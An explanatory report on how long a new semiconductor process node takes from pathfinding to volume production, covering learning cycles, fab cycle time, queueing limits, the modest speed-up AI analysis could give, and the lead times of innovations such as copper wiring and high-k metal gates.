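# The critical path of a new semiconductor process node, from pathfinding to volume production

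## What a process node is and the stages it passes through

A process node is a generation of the technology for manufacturing computer chips. It consists of a process flow, the sequence of factory steps that turns a blank wafer into working chips, and a set of design rules, the geometric limits a chip's layout must meet for the factory to be able to make the chip. N2 is a node of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to its customers' designs), and 18A is one of Intel's. Few companies still work at the leading edge. WikiChip's *Technology Node* listed three in 2020: Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

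TSMC has brought a new node into volume production every two to three years. AnandTech's 2022 *TSMC Roadmap Update* dates the start of volume production to the second quarter of 2018 for N7 and the second quarter of 2020 for N5. N3 followed in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025. Each node took much longer to develop than the two to three years between nodes, so TSMC always has several in progress.

### How a chip is built

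A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and the factory, or fab, makes dozens or hundreds of copies of a chip on it at once. The fab builds the chips upward, one mask layer at a time. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. A developer washes away part of the resist, an etching machine cuts the film through the openings, and a cleaning step strips off the remaining resist. The next layer must line up with this one to within a few nanometres.

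The transistors, the switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom, and the metal levels above wire them together. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light. SemiAnalysis expected an N3 wafer to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and AnandTech's earlier *TSMC Roadmap Update* put the total number of process steps at well over 1,000.

Wafers travel through the fab in lots, usually of up to 25. The trip took about three months on N5, according to SemiAnalysis, and considerably longer on N3. That delay limits how quickly engineers can complete a learning cycle, which is one round of planning an experiment, processing wafers, measuring them, analysing the results and deciding what to change.

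### What changes from one node to the next

A new node usually packs transistors and wires more tightly. It may also introduce new materials, lithography or transistor shapes. In N3 and the nodes just before it, current flows through an upright fin of silicon, and the gate, the electrode that switches the current, wraps around three sides of the fin. In N2, a stack of thin horizontal nanosheets replaces the fin, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control of the current, but engineers have to rework most of the steps that make the transistor.

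Some nodes change far less than others. TSMC's A13 is a version of its coming A14 node with the layout optically shrunk to 97% of its size, and it can be used to make chips designed to A14's rules. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028 and of A13 a year later. A derivative node like A13 reuses most of the work done for the original, so it doesn't need the long development time of a full node such as N2 or A14.

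The number in a process node's name no longer corresponds to any physical dimension. Until the late 1990s it was roughly the length of the transistor's gate. Intel's 0.5-micrometre process, according to WikiChip, had gates 0.5 micrometres long. But its 0.25-micrometre process of 1997 had gates of 0.20 micrometres, and its 45-nanometre process had gates of 25 nanometres. For a time the industry's roadmap instead used half the spacing of the lowest metal wires, but today's names follow neither measurement. Intel's 10-nanometre process was comparable to what the foundries sold as 7-nanometre.

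Each full node still takes a name about 0.7 times the last, because shrinking both dimensions of a circuit to 0.7 of their former size halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, which is exactly 0.7 times the 2 nanometres of N2. If these names were real lengths, A14 would hold twice as many transistors as N2 in the same area. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei instead promised close to 20% more chip density, along with 10 to 15% more speed at the same power or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed.

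### The stages

Companies divide the work in different ways. Tinker, in *Process Development and Process Integration of Semiconductor Devices*, drew on fifteen years at IBM and Texas Instruments to describe IBM's checkpoints: T0 and T1 for basic development, T2 for extensive functional and reliability testing, and S0 onward for release to manufacturing. A finer division has eight stages:

1. Materials research starts from a physical limit of existing transistors or wiring and looks for a material or device that gets around it. Universities, chipmakers' own laboratories and institutes such as imec in Belgium do most of it. It yields demonstrations on single devices or small test structures, and an idea leaves this stage when a chipmaker takes it up as a candidate for a particular node.
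2. In pathfinding, a chipmaker's development team weighs those candidates against targets for speed, power, density and cost, using simulations and trial wafers. Toolmakers advise on what their machines can do, and large customers on what they would buy. The stage ends when the chipmaker commits to a transistor design, the key dimensions and draft design rules.
3. Module development turns that choice into recipes. A module is a group of steps that builds one part of the structure, such as the gate or one metal level, and engineers tune it largely on short loops, experiments that run only part of the flow and return results in days or weeks. Toolmakers supply each machine with a starting process, which the chipmaker's process engineers adjust until the module meets its specification.
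4. Integration joins the modules into one flow. A comparatively small group of integration engineers sends full-flow lots through every step, yielding working transistors and wiring, and settles the conflicts between modules. Their output is a stable baseline process, good enough for the chipmaker to judge the node as a whole.
5. Readiness tests take wafers from that baseline with a test vehicle on them, a chip built to measure the process and never sold, such as a large array of SRAM memory. The chipmaker's yield engineers track yield, the share of chips that work, and defect density (D0), the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. The stage ends when both reach the levels that management has set for admitting products.
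6. Reliability qualification begins with chips that work and asks how long they will keep working. Reliability engineers stress them with heat, voltage and current to estimate years of ageing from weeks or months of testing. At IBM an independent assurance group ran the final qualification, so the people who had built the process did not decide whether it passed.
7. First products start from the process design kit (PDK), the rules, device models and libraries with which customers design for the node. A lead customer completes a design and hands it over for mask making, the step called tape-out, and the foundry makes early wafers in risk production, before the process has reached its full production targets. The stage ends when the customer approves the chips for sale.
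8. The ramp takes an approved product and an equipped fab from first production to planned volume and mature yield. The fab's manufacturing staff run it, while toolmakers install and tune more machines. It is over when output and yield level off at the plan.

The stages overlap more than a numbered list suggests. According to TSMC's *Operational Highlights*, the company was still setting up the N2 baseline, raising yield and evaluating reliability in 2023, the same year major customers finished designing circuit blocks for N2 and began to test them in silicon. In 2025, when N2 entered volume production, TSMC was also consolidating the baseline, improving yield, running reliability qualification and receiving new tape-outs. Although the company's one-line summaries show only that these activities shared a calendar year, they rule out a sequence in which each stage finishes before the next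 begins.

Customers have good reason to start early, since a chip design takes years and a foundry needs designs to ramp production. Starting early is risky, though, because a late change to the process can force a change to the design. The ramp also overlaps with development. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei explained that the company gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because a fast ramp needs close contact with research and development.

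Successive nodes also overlap. TSMC started developing A14 in 2023, two years before N2 reached volume production, and was already exploring what might come after A14. In 2024, A14 was in baseline setup and yield learning.

### Critical path and slack

Because so much of the work runs in parallel, the project takes less time than the sum of its stages. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. A task off that chain has slack, the amount of time it can slip without delaying the finish.

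This example uses a node with four tasks. Wei gave two to three years for building a fab and one to two years for ramping it, so the example uses the midpoints, 30 and 18 months. The other two durations are invented.

| Task | Months | Must wait for | Earliest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Develop the process | 24 | nothing | month 0 | 0 |
| B. Design the first product | 18 | A | month 24 | 0 |
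| C. Build and equip the fab | 30 | nothing | month 0 | 12 months |
| D. Ramp | 18 | B and C | month 42 | 0 |

The chain A–B–D takes 24 + 18 + 18 = 60 months, and the chain C–D takes 48. The project therefore takes five years. The fab could open a year late without delaying the project, so building the fab faster would not shorten it.

If better software halves process development from 24 months to 12, the project ends at month 48, a year earlier. Halving development again, to 6 months, doesn't change the end date, because the project then has to wait for the fab. The two cuts remove 18 months of work but bring the node forward by only 12 months. Any estimate of how much time AI could save therefore has to account for how long the tasks it doesn't touch will take.

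Real dependencies are less clear-cut than those in the table. A chipmaker can start building the fab before the process is ready, but it cannot finalize the list of machines until it knows which steps the process includes. Customers start designing with early versions of the PDK, well before task A is complete.

### N2 as a reference timeline

N2 is the most recent TSMC node to have gone all the way from announcement to volume production, and its public dates are these:

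- 2020: TSMC disclosed in its annual report that research and development on 2-nanometre technology had begun, as DIGITIMES reported.
- April 2022: Wei gave the schedule, with first production toward the end of 2024 and high volume near the end of 2025, according to Taiwan News.
- 2023: TSMC reported early test results, with high performance and the wafer yield it expected at that point in development.
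- Around the end of 2024: risk production. TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC had completed a limited run at its Baoshan fab in Hsinchu.
- Fourth quarter of 2025: volume production began at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, as Wei confirmed on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

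According to SemiAnalysis, the year between risk production and volume production is normal. TSMC also kept to its 2022 schedule, so N2 is a fair example of a project that went well, but it is of little use for understanding how a project goes wrong.

Volume production begins when the fab starts making product wafers in quantity, and sales come later. For N3, Wei told investors to expect production in the second half of 2022 and revenue in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers needed that long to get through the fab. N2 first appeared as a separate share of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

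### What "five to seven years" includes

In July 2026 Wei told investors that developing a new technology such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up "now takes five to seven years". He gave no breakdown, and he used other figures on the same call. In his prepared remarks, he said that developing "the technology and product", preparing capacity and ramping to high volume takes more than five years. Asked later about rival foundries, he said it takes "about five years" for a customer to choose a foundry, learn its technology on testchips and then wait for capacity and the ramp. The five-to-seven-year figure covers the period from the start of process development to the end of the ramp, which comes after the date on which a company announces volume production.

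Development, fab construction and the production ramp do not fit into seven years unless they overlap. A14 went into development in 2023, and TSMC plans risk production for 2027, about four years later. 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that Wei reaffirmed this schedule in October 2026. A fab takes two to three years to build and the ramp takes one to two, so the total would be seven to nine years if each stage followed the last. Roughly two years of construction must therefore run alongside development.

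Wei had a motive to stress the difficulty, since analysts keep asking him about competitors and he answers that there are "no shortcuts". But the timelines of N2 and A14 are consistent with his range, and both fall toward its upper end. N2 took about five and a half years to go from its disclosure in 2020 to volume production, and a ramp of one to two years brings the total to about seven. If A14 keeps to its schedule, it will take about five years to reach volume production and six or seven to finish its ramp.

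The figure excludes materials research. When TSMC announced nanosheets for N2, Wei said the company had been working on them for more than 15 years (TSMC, 2022). N2 took at least 18 years from the start of that work.

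## Where the time goes in one development cycle

Most of the technical work on a new node consists of learning cycles, which take anywhere from days to months. The speedup a cycle could get from faster analysis depends mainly on how long its wafers spend in the fab.

Suppose engineers want to know whether a thinner insulating film under the gate makes transistors faster without making them leak too much current. To time the development cycle, they record when planning, mask making, wafer processing, measurement, analysis and decision each start and end. They also need to record what each step was waiting for, because a step that holds nothing else up isn't on the critical path.

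### From the question to the decision

In planning, engineers run simulations and choose the splits, the different treatments that wafers in the same lot will get. They could divide a lot of 25 wafers into five groups of five, give each group a different film thickness, and compare all five thicknesses in one pass through the fab.

An experiment needs new masks only if it changes a pattern, so changing a film's thickness doesn't require any. In an industry survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering in 2017, mask shops took an average of 7.3 days to make and ship a mask for the 28-nanometre generation, 12.8 days for 16 and 20 nanometres, and 8.7 days for 14 nanometres. They expected 9.5 days for 10 and 7 nanometres. An electron beam draws each pattern, which takes longer as the pattern gets finer. A new machine with 262,144 beams had cut the writing time for one mask from 30 hours to 10.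 Data preparation, inspection and verification also took time, so a mask written in less than half a day could still take a week or more to arrive.

Wafer processing comes next, and in a full-flow lot it takes longer than all the other steps combined. Engineers then measure the wafers, mostly with electrical tests on the transistors and wiring. During analysis, they explain the measurements, sometimes by cutting open a faulty structure and looking at it under an electron microscope. Finally, someone with authority over the process decides what to try in the next lot.

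In *Faster learning cycles*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson divides the cycle more coarsely, into time to question, time to answer and time to decision. He watched chipmakers save money by centralising their analysis laboratories or outsourcing the work, and says the average time to answer rose from 0.5–1 day to 1–2 weeks. He calculates that a company that loses 13 days per cycle falls a year behind after a month.

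That calculation only works if engineers ask a new question every day and can't ask it until they have the previous answer (30 × 13 = 390 days). Hutcheson concedes that reality "wasn't quite as clean". In a chain of six full-flow cycles, the same delay would add 78 days, which is still a serious loss. He adds that engineers who have waited two weeks for a result need time to get back into the problem. But he names no companies and gives no data to support his averages, so his figures are best read as an experienced observer's estimate.

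### Time in tools and time in queues

A wafer in the fab is either in a tool (a processing machine), travelling between tools or waiting for one. It spends most of its time waiting, according to an EmbeddedRelated article on fab cycle time, the time a wafer takes from start to finish. A reader commented under the Semiconductor Engineering article that fabs often aim for a cycle time two to three times what a wafer would need if it never had to wait. By that rule of thumb, waiting takes up half to two-thirds of the cycle time.

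Wafers also wait inside the tools while the rest of their lot is processed. Robert Leachman, who studies fab operations at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Semiconductor Engineering the example of a scanner that exposes a wafer in one minute. The lot can't leave until its last wafer is done, so it may be 45 minutes before a robot can take it away.

The average time a lot spends in a fab equals the number of lots inside divided by the rate at which they pass through, a relationship known as Little's law. With 12,000 lots inside and 4,000 starting each month, a lot takes three months on average. A fab manager can therefore shorten this time by letting fewer lots in, but some machines then have less to do.

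Queues grow out of proportion as a machine approaches full use. For a single machine and lots that arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait:

wait = t × u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2

Here t is the average processing time, u is the share of time the machine is busy, and c is the standard deviation of the processing time divided by its average. If t is one hour and c is 1, the waits are as follows.

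| Share of time the machine is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours |

Lots wait because arrivals and job times are irregular. When several lots arrive close together or a job runs long, a queue forms, and the machine can clear it only with spare capacity, which is only 5% at 95% use. If every job took exactly an hour (c = 0), the waits in the table would halve, and if lots also arrived at regular intervals, there would be no queue.

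Fabs accept the queues because idle machines are expensive. Shang-Yi Chiang, who took charge of research and development at TSMC in 1997, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that depreciation makes up 55% of a fab's costs even at large scale. On a small development line, most of the equipment stands idle because the machines work at very different speeds. By his account, 16-nanometre technology needs about 300 different pieces of equipment. Some process 300 wafers an hour, while an epitaxy machine, which grows crystalline silicon, processes three. A line with one of each can therefore produce only three wafers an hour, and buying a second epitaxy machine doubles its output.

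The formula describes one machine, and real fabs are more complicated. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* compared the theory with 18 months of factory data, about 2,200 weekly observations grouped by type of equipment. Variability in processing time had the strongest correlation with cycle time, at 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Utilisation had a correlation of −0.10, so busier equipment tended to have slightly shorter cycle times.

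INFICON, which sells fab-management products, suggests that managers send extra staff to equipment when it gets busy, which would hide the effect of utilisation in the data. The company also says its model leaves out important influences, such as the mix of recipes on machines that process many wafers at once. The study therefore doesn't show that a fab can fill its machines without lengthening its cycle time. It is a good reason not to use the simple formula to forecast a particular fab's cycle time, but the formula still explains why a development manager who wants fast results has to leave some capacity unused.

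### Days per mask layer

A more complex process takes longer even in an equally well-run fab, so engineers compare fabs by dividing processing time by the number of mask layers. Leachman's 2017 figures were 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and 0.8 in the best fabs. Semiconductor Engineering counted 40 to 50 layers at 28 nanometres and about 60 at 14 and 10 nanometres, and expected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres. At one day per layer, processing time would have risen from roughly 40 days at 28 nanometres to more than 80 at 7 nanometres.

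Wafers took longer to get through the fab even though the tools got faster. Scanners went from exposing 100 wafers an hour to 275, but chipmakers were adding steps faster than toolmakers could speed them up. Much of the increase in steps came from multiple patterning, in which a fab prints one fine layer in two or more rounds of exposure and etching. EUV lithography can replace several of those rounds with one. In 2017, a marketing director at ASML, which makes the EUV scanners, predicted that EUV would cut at least a month from a wafer's time in the fab at 7 nanometres.

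The newest cycle time figures for 2 nanometres come from a talk by Rapidus, a Japanese foundry founded in 2022 that has yet to start mass production. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company put the typical cycle time at 120 days and promised 50 days for its own ordinary lots and 15 for hot lots, which go to the front of every queue. The 120-day figure (about 17 weeks) is plausible, although Rapidus has a commercial interest in making competitors look slow. According to EmbeddedRelated, the US Semiconductor Industry Association gave 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes in 2021.

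The last three rows below assume that a 2-nanometre process has 80 to 100 mask layers.

| Period | Days per mask layer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 1.4 to 2.8 | Berkeley's benchmarks of five fabs, in EmbeddedRelated |
| 2010 | 2.5 | Industry survey, in EmbeddedRelated |
| 2017 | 1 to 1.5 (best fabs 0.8) | Leachman's estimate, in Semiconductor Engineering |
| 2019 | 1.5 to 2 | Qualcomm engineer's presentation, in EmbeddedRelated |
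| 2025, typical 2 nm | 1.2 to 1.5 | 120 days, Rapidus's figure for the industry |
| Rapidus, ordinary lots | 0.5 to 0.6 | 50 days, promised |
| Rapidus, hot lots | 0.15 to 0.19 | 15 days, promised |

The time per layer has changed little in 25 years. Wafers now take longer to get through the fab mostly because they have more layers. A new process starts out slower and speeds up as it matures, so the first development lots may take longer than the typical figure unless they get priority.

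### Six cycles and three shifts

Chiang credits much of TSMC's rise to faster learning cycles. In the oral history, he recalls a dinner, apparently around 2000, with fellow board members of Sematech, an American research consortium. They said their companies all needed two years to develop a generation and asked how TSMC did it in one or one and a half. He thinks one of them was hinting that TSMC took technology from its customers.

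He answered that a generation took about six learning cycles, plus some short loops. TSMC's research engineers worked three shifts, so its research wafers moved 24 hours a day, while his rivals' engineers worked one shift and their wafers moved for eight hours. "So, my wafers go three times faster," he told them, and said he would win even against people twice as smart.

Chiang then qualifies the claim, saying that three to one is "kind of a little bit exaggerated" because a night shift usually isn't very effective. He knew from experience that research wafers moved much faster at TSMC than at Hewlett-Packard, where he had worked for 17 years, but he calls HP a poor benchmark. TSMC also gained time on repairs. If a machine broke down at two in the morning, TSMC called an engineer in at once, whereas an American fab would wait until people came to work.

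His own dates also imply less than a threefold gain, since two years is only 1.3 to 2 times as long as one to one and a half years. Even a factor of 1.3 is large for a change that required no new technology, but a fab that already runs around the clock can't make this gain again. Spread over six cycles, the rivals' two years come to four months per cycle, about as long as a typical 2-nanometre wafer now spends in the fab before anyone can analyse it.

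### What faster analysis can save

The effect of faster analysis depends on the kind of experiment. These two cases use invented but reasonable durations, in days. In both, the engineers reuse existing masks and have planned the experiment in advance.

| | Full-flow lot | Short loop |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 80 | 5 |
| Measurement | 10 | (within the 5 days) |
| Analysis and decision | 14 + 7 | 10 |
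| Whole cycle | 111 | 15 |
| Cycle without analysis and decision | 90 | 5 |
| Speed-up | 1.23 | 3 |

If an AI system could analyse the measurements and choose the next experiment instantly, the full-flow cycle would fall from 111 days to 90, a speed-up of 1.23 times. The short loop would fall from 15 days to 5, so engineers could run three in the time one takes today.

Amdahl's law states the general limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel, and it holds for any process with a part that doesn't get faster. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, then

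speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). In the full-flow lot, analysis and decision make up 21 of 111 days, so p is 0.19 and the limit is 1.23. Making them twice as fast gives a speed-up of 1.10, and making them ten times as fast gives 1.21. In the short loop, p is two-thirds, and the same improvements give 1.5 and 2.5.

The maximum speed-up from removing analysis and decision time rises as wafer processing gets shorter. It is only 1.16 times if processing takes 120 days instead of 80, but 1.35 times with the 50 days Rapidus has promised and 1.84 times with 15 days. A company that speeds up its fab therefore has more reason to speed up its analysis.

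Applying Amdahl's law to Chiang's story also gives a rough estimate of how much of his rivals' development time went to moving wafers. If TSMC's wafers really did move three times as fast and nothing else differed, a ratio between 1.3 and 2 puts that share between 38% and 75%. The assumption is generous, since the companies differed in many other ways.

Besides shortening a cycle, better analysis could make one unnecessary, for example by ruling out an experiment before anyone runs it. In the full-flow case, that would save 111 days, more than five times as much as instant analysis of the results.

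### Analysis that runs alongside the wafers

The 111-day cycle assumes that the fab is idle while engineers analyse and decide. But a development line has many lots in progress, and engineers study one lot's results while others are still going through the flow. The analysis causes no delay if the next lot would have run the same way whatever the results.

Engineers can overlap analysis with processing even when the next lot depends on the results. If the step they may want to change comes 30 days into the flow and everything before it stays the same, they can start the next lot as soon as they have measured the last one, then decide on the change before the wafers reach that step. The 21 days of analysis and decision fit within those 30 days, so the cycle already takes 90 days, and even instant analysis would not shorten it.

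Running more lots in parallel gives engineers more results per month, but it doesn't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. If engineers need one lot's result to choose the transistor structure for the next, and that choice affects the first layer, they can't start the next lot until they have the result.

Intel took a long calibration step off the critical path when it prepared for its first high-NA EUV scanner, which prints finer patterns than earlier EUV scanners. Light blurs small shapes, so engineers use a model to distort the shapes on the mask to compensate. They normally calibrate this model on wafers from the actual scanner, which SemiAnalysis reports traditionally takes many months after the scanner is accepted. Intel calibrated its model before the scanner was available, using simulations and exposures on an older type of EUV scanner, so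 the masks were ready in time for the new scanner's qualification. Intel risked getting the masks wrong, because models that lack real wafer data are usually inaccurate.

### Priority lots and part-finished wafers

The simplest way to get a wafer lot through the fab sooner is to process it ahead of other lots. Foundries sell more than one level of priority processing, and development teams use it for their most urgent experiments.

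Giving some lots priority makes the others wait longer. The machine in the earlier example is busy 90% of the time, and lots wait an average of nine hours for it. If hot lots use 5% of the machine's time, queueing theory predicts that they will wait just under one hour on average, while ordinary lots will wait 9.5 hours, only half an hour longer than before. If half of all lots are hot, hot lots wait 1.6 hours and ordinary lots wait more than 16. The average over all lots is nine hours in both cases. A fab can therefore use priority to speed up a few experiments greatly, but not to speed up every lot, and even a lot that never waits still needs its processing time in the tools.

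Fabs can also start from partly processed wafers. EmbeddedRelated describes a stock of these, called a "wafer bank". Pericom Semiconductor, a maker of relatively simple chips, could finish a variety of products from such wafers in as little as five weeks. In process development, a team working on the upper metal levels could likewise stock wafers with finished transistors, but this wouldn't help with experiments on the transistors.

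### Single-wafer processing at Rapidus

Some tools, mainly furnaces and cleaning baths, usually process a whole batch of wafers at once. This saves money, but the first wafers to arrive must wait for the batch to fill, and every wafer in it gets the same treatment. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time in all the steps that build the transistors. In a press release, Rapidus (2025) says engineers can adjust the process on a single wafer, inspect it and, if the change works, apply it to the wafers that follow. In principle, this allows a small learning cycle within a single lot.

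Tom's Hardware points out that some single-wafer tools handle fewer wafers per hour than batch tools, which makes production more expensive and could lengthen cycle times. Rapidus expects fewer defects and better control to outweigh these drawbacks. Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that Rapidus also feeds data on each wafer to AI models, which the company says will speed up yield learning and shorten turnaround.

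The best evidence of speed so far comes from Rapidus itself. According to Converge Digest, the company had working 2-nanometre transistors by July 10, 2025, 12 days after the first lot entered the fab. That is impressive for a fab whose construction began in September 2023. But a transistor can be tested before the fab has built all the wiring above it, so this result doesn't confirm 15 days for a complete wafer. A first lot in a nearly empty fab also doesn't have to wait for machines. Rapidus plans to scale up to 25,000 wafers per month, and its promise of 50 days for ordinary lots will be hard to judge until the fab is busy.

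Rapidus's quick first result hasn't kept the rest of its project on schedule. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had functioning transistors but was having much more trouble combining them into memory cells. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Nikkei report that Rapidus had delayed mass production of its high-performance chips to fiscal 2028 or later because customers' growing demands had slowed work on the design kit. Its standard chips were still due in the second half of fiscal 2027.

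### Masks, wafers and tests under one roof

Terafab, a joint venture of SpaceX and Tesla, is supposed to shorten the cycle by putting all the physical steps in one place. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, plans to begin with a research fab in Austin, Texas. Sherwood News quotes him as saying that a single building will hold the equipment to make a mask, make the chip, test it and make another mask, in "an incredibly fast recursive loop". He was talking mainly about improving chip designs, but a process team would benefit from it too.

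A mask shop next door would save shipping time and let the team put its own masks first. If making new masks adds ten days to the 111-day cycle, making them instantly would cut the cycle from 121 days to 111, a speed-up of 1.09. Wafer processing would still take 80 of the 111 days.

According to NeuronFeed's *Musk Unveils $20B Terafab Chip Factory in Austin*, Musk said the research fab could produce new chip versions daily, with a turnaround of less than a week. Daily output is conceivable even with a slow process, since a fab can start a new version every day while others are in progress. The turnaround is harder to achieve, because for a process with 80 to 100 mask layers, one week leaves about two hours per layer for deposition, lithography, etching, cleaning and transport between them. Rapidus's promise for hot lots allows about four hours per layer. A week would be more realistic for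 a much simpler chip, or for a change to the last few layers on part-finished wafers.

By October 2026 Musk was describing a slower pace. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported that he planned to make and test about ten chip designs a year at the research site. If the designs ran one after another, each cycle would take about 36 days, but overlapping designs could each take much longer. He also said that his team did not yet know how to make chips but would find a way. Fortune (2026) noted that he has no background in semiconductor production and a history of over-promising on timelines. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reported that he was targeting the third quarter of 2028 for volume production, with "big error bars".

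## How long new materials and transistor designs take to reach production

The materials and transistor designs in a new node are often much older than the node, as nanosheets were when TSMC adopted them for N2. This earlier research can still delay a node, because a chipmaker can only choose from the ideas that are ready when pathfinding begins.

The table covers five changes that reached production. Copper replaced aluminium in the wiring. High-k metal gates replaced both the gate and the insulating film under it. FinFETs and nanosheets changed the shape of the transistor. Backside power delivery puts the power wires underneath the transistors, which leaves more room above for the signal wires.

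The first demonstration is the earliest working film, wire or transistor of the kind that later went into production. The near-product demonstration is the first to combine the main elements in a form a factory might use.

| Innovation | First demonstration | Near-product demonstration | First volume product | Years from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring | End of 1989: IBM plates copper into trenches on a wafer | 1995: IBM's copper-wired chips pass preliminary stress tests | June 1998: IBM | 8.5 and 3 |
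| High-k metal gate | December 1999: a University of Texas team tests ultra-thin hafnium oxide | November 2003: Intel reports transistors with both new materials | November 2007: Intel's Penryn processors | 8 and 4 |
| FinFET | December 1998: a team at the University of California, Berkeley, makes n-type devices | June 2006: Intel combines fins with high-k metal gates | April 2012: Intel's Ivy Bridge processors | 13 and 6 |
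| Nanosheets | December 2003: Samsung stacks channels inside one gate | June 2017: IBM and partners build them at the dimensions of a future node | June 2022: Samsung's 3-nanometre process | 18.5 and 5 |
| Backside power | June 2022: imec wires FinFETs from both sides of the wafer | June 2023: Intel reports a working processor test chip | January 2026: Intel's Panther Lake processors | 3.5 and 2.5 |

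The time from first demonstration to product ranges from 3.5 to 18.5 years, but from the near-product demonstration it is only 2.5 to 6.

Other start dates are defensible, and some change the lead times a lot. Hitachi researchers built a fin-shaped transistor in 1989, which would make the FinFET's lead time 22 years. The first transistor with a gate all the way around a horizontal channel dates from 1990, so nanosheets could have taken more than 31 years. Backside power would have taken about six years if counted from the design studies that imec and Arm published in 2019, before anyone had a working circuit. The end dates are also debatable. For nanosheets, Samsung announced only "initial production" in June 2022, and counting to TSMC's N2 instead would add more than three years.

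Paolo Gargini, who was Intel's director of technology strategy and chaired the industry's roadmap, has a rule of thumb for how long a new technology takes to reach the market. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports that universities and laboratories need about ten years, and then chipmakers and toolmakers bring the technology to market by about year 15. Gargini said that money buys more people and equipment, but "you can't buy more time". His five years for industry roughly match the last column of the table. The table supports his ten years of research less clearly, since the gap between the two demonstrations was 1 year for backside power and 13.5 years for nanosheets.

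### Copper wiring

Copper wires have about 40% less resistance than aluminium ones, according to IBM's *Copper interconnects*. But copper atoms migrate into silicon and ruin its electrical properties, and a few stray atoms could contaminate the machines in a factory that also made aluminium chips. Chipmakers etched aluminium into wires but had no good way to do the same with copper, so IBM's researchers etched trenches in the insulator, lined them with a barrier film, filled them with copper and polished off the excess. They named this method damascene, after an old technique for inlaying metal.

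IBM electroplated its first damascene wafers around the start of 1990. Andricacos, who worked on the project, writes in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* that the team needed only a few months to see that plating gave better copper than any other method it was trying. Additives in the plating bath slow the growth of copper, and more of them reach the top of a trench than the bottom, so the copper grows fastest at the bottom and fills the trench without leaving a void.

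By 1993 the project was close to cancellation. IBM was in financial trouble, and it was switching from bipolar transistors, for which it had planned to use copper, to CMOS, the type that nearly all chips use today. The researchers had tried to change the insulator at the same time, from silicon dioxide to polyimide, a plastic that was too soft and raised other doubts about reliability and manufacturing. IBM's chip plant in Burlington, Vermont, gave the researchers a list of nine obstacles and six weeks to show they could overcome them.

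The team went back to silicon dioxide and adopted dual damascene, which fills a wire and the vertical connection beneath it in one step. Edelstein (2017), in *One big wire change from 1997 still helping chips achieve tiny scale*, recalls that his colleagues in development and manufacturing had no interest in copper until it worked in a real chip. Copper passed preliminary stress tests in 1995, and they committed to it. Development and qualification took two more years. Andricacos dates the first shipments to June 1998, and IBM (1998) announced the first copper microprocessors on September 1.

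Lack of demand explains little of the 8.5 years copper took to reach production. Edelstein thought aluminium had one or two nodes left, so copper arrived about when chipmakers needed it. IBM spent about half the time on versions it could not manufacture and the other half on the one it sold. Toolmakers also had to develop plating machines, because plating was new to this part of the fab. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan names Novellus, Applied Materials, Semitool and Ebara among the companies that competed to supply them.

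### High-k metal gates

A transistor's gate acts on the silicon through an insulating film, and the effect is stronger when the film's capacitance is higher. The capacitance per unit area is

C = κ × ε₀ / t

where t is the film's thickness, ε₀ is a physical constant and κ is the material's dielectric constant, which is 3.9 for silicon dioxide. For decades chipmakers raised C by making the film thinner. In the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Robert Doering of Texas Instruments described an experimental Intel transistor whose film was 0.8 nanometres thick, less than three layers of atoms. Electrons tunnel straight through a film that thin.

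A material with a higher κ can be thicker for the same capacitance. Engineers compare such films by their equivalent oxide thickness, t × 3.9/κ. Hafnium oxide has a κ of roughly 20, so three nanometres of it should act like 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide. In practice, a thin layer of silicon oxide forms underneath and cancels part of the gain. Nieh, Jeon and colleagues (1999) reached an equivalent thickness of 1.15 nanometres, with low leakage and good reliability in their tests.

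The usual gate material, polycrystalline silicon, didn't work well with the new film, so engineers needed two metals to replace it, one for n-type and one for p-type transistors. The metals also had to survive a later heat treatment. Intel's engineers wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2007) that the search was full of dead ends, especially for the p-type metal. Mark Bohr, one of those engineers, spoke of "literally hundreds of material options" in BetaNews' *Intel Reinvents the Transistor* (2007). The engineers eventually chose to build the gate after the heat treatment, which committed Intel's whole next generation of processors to that approach.

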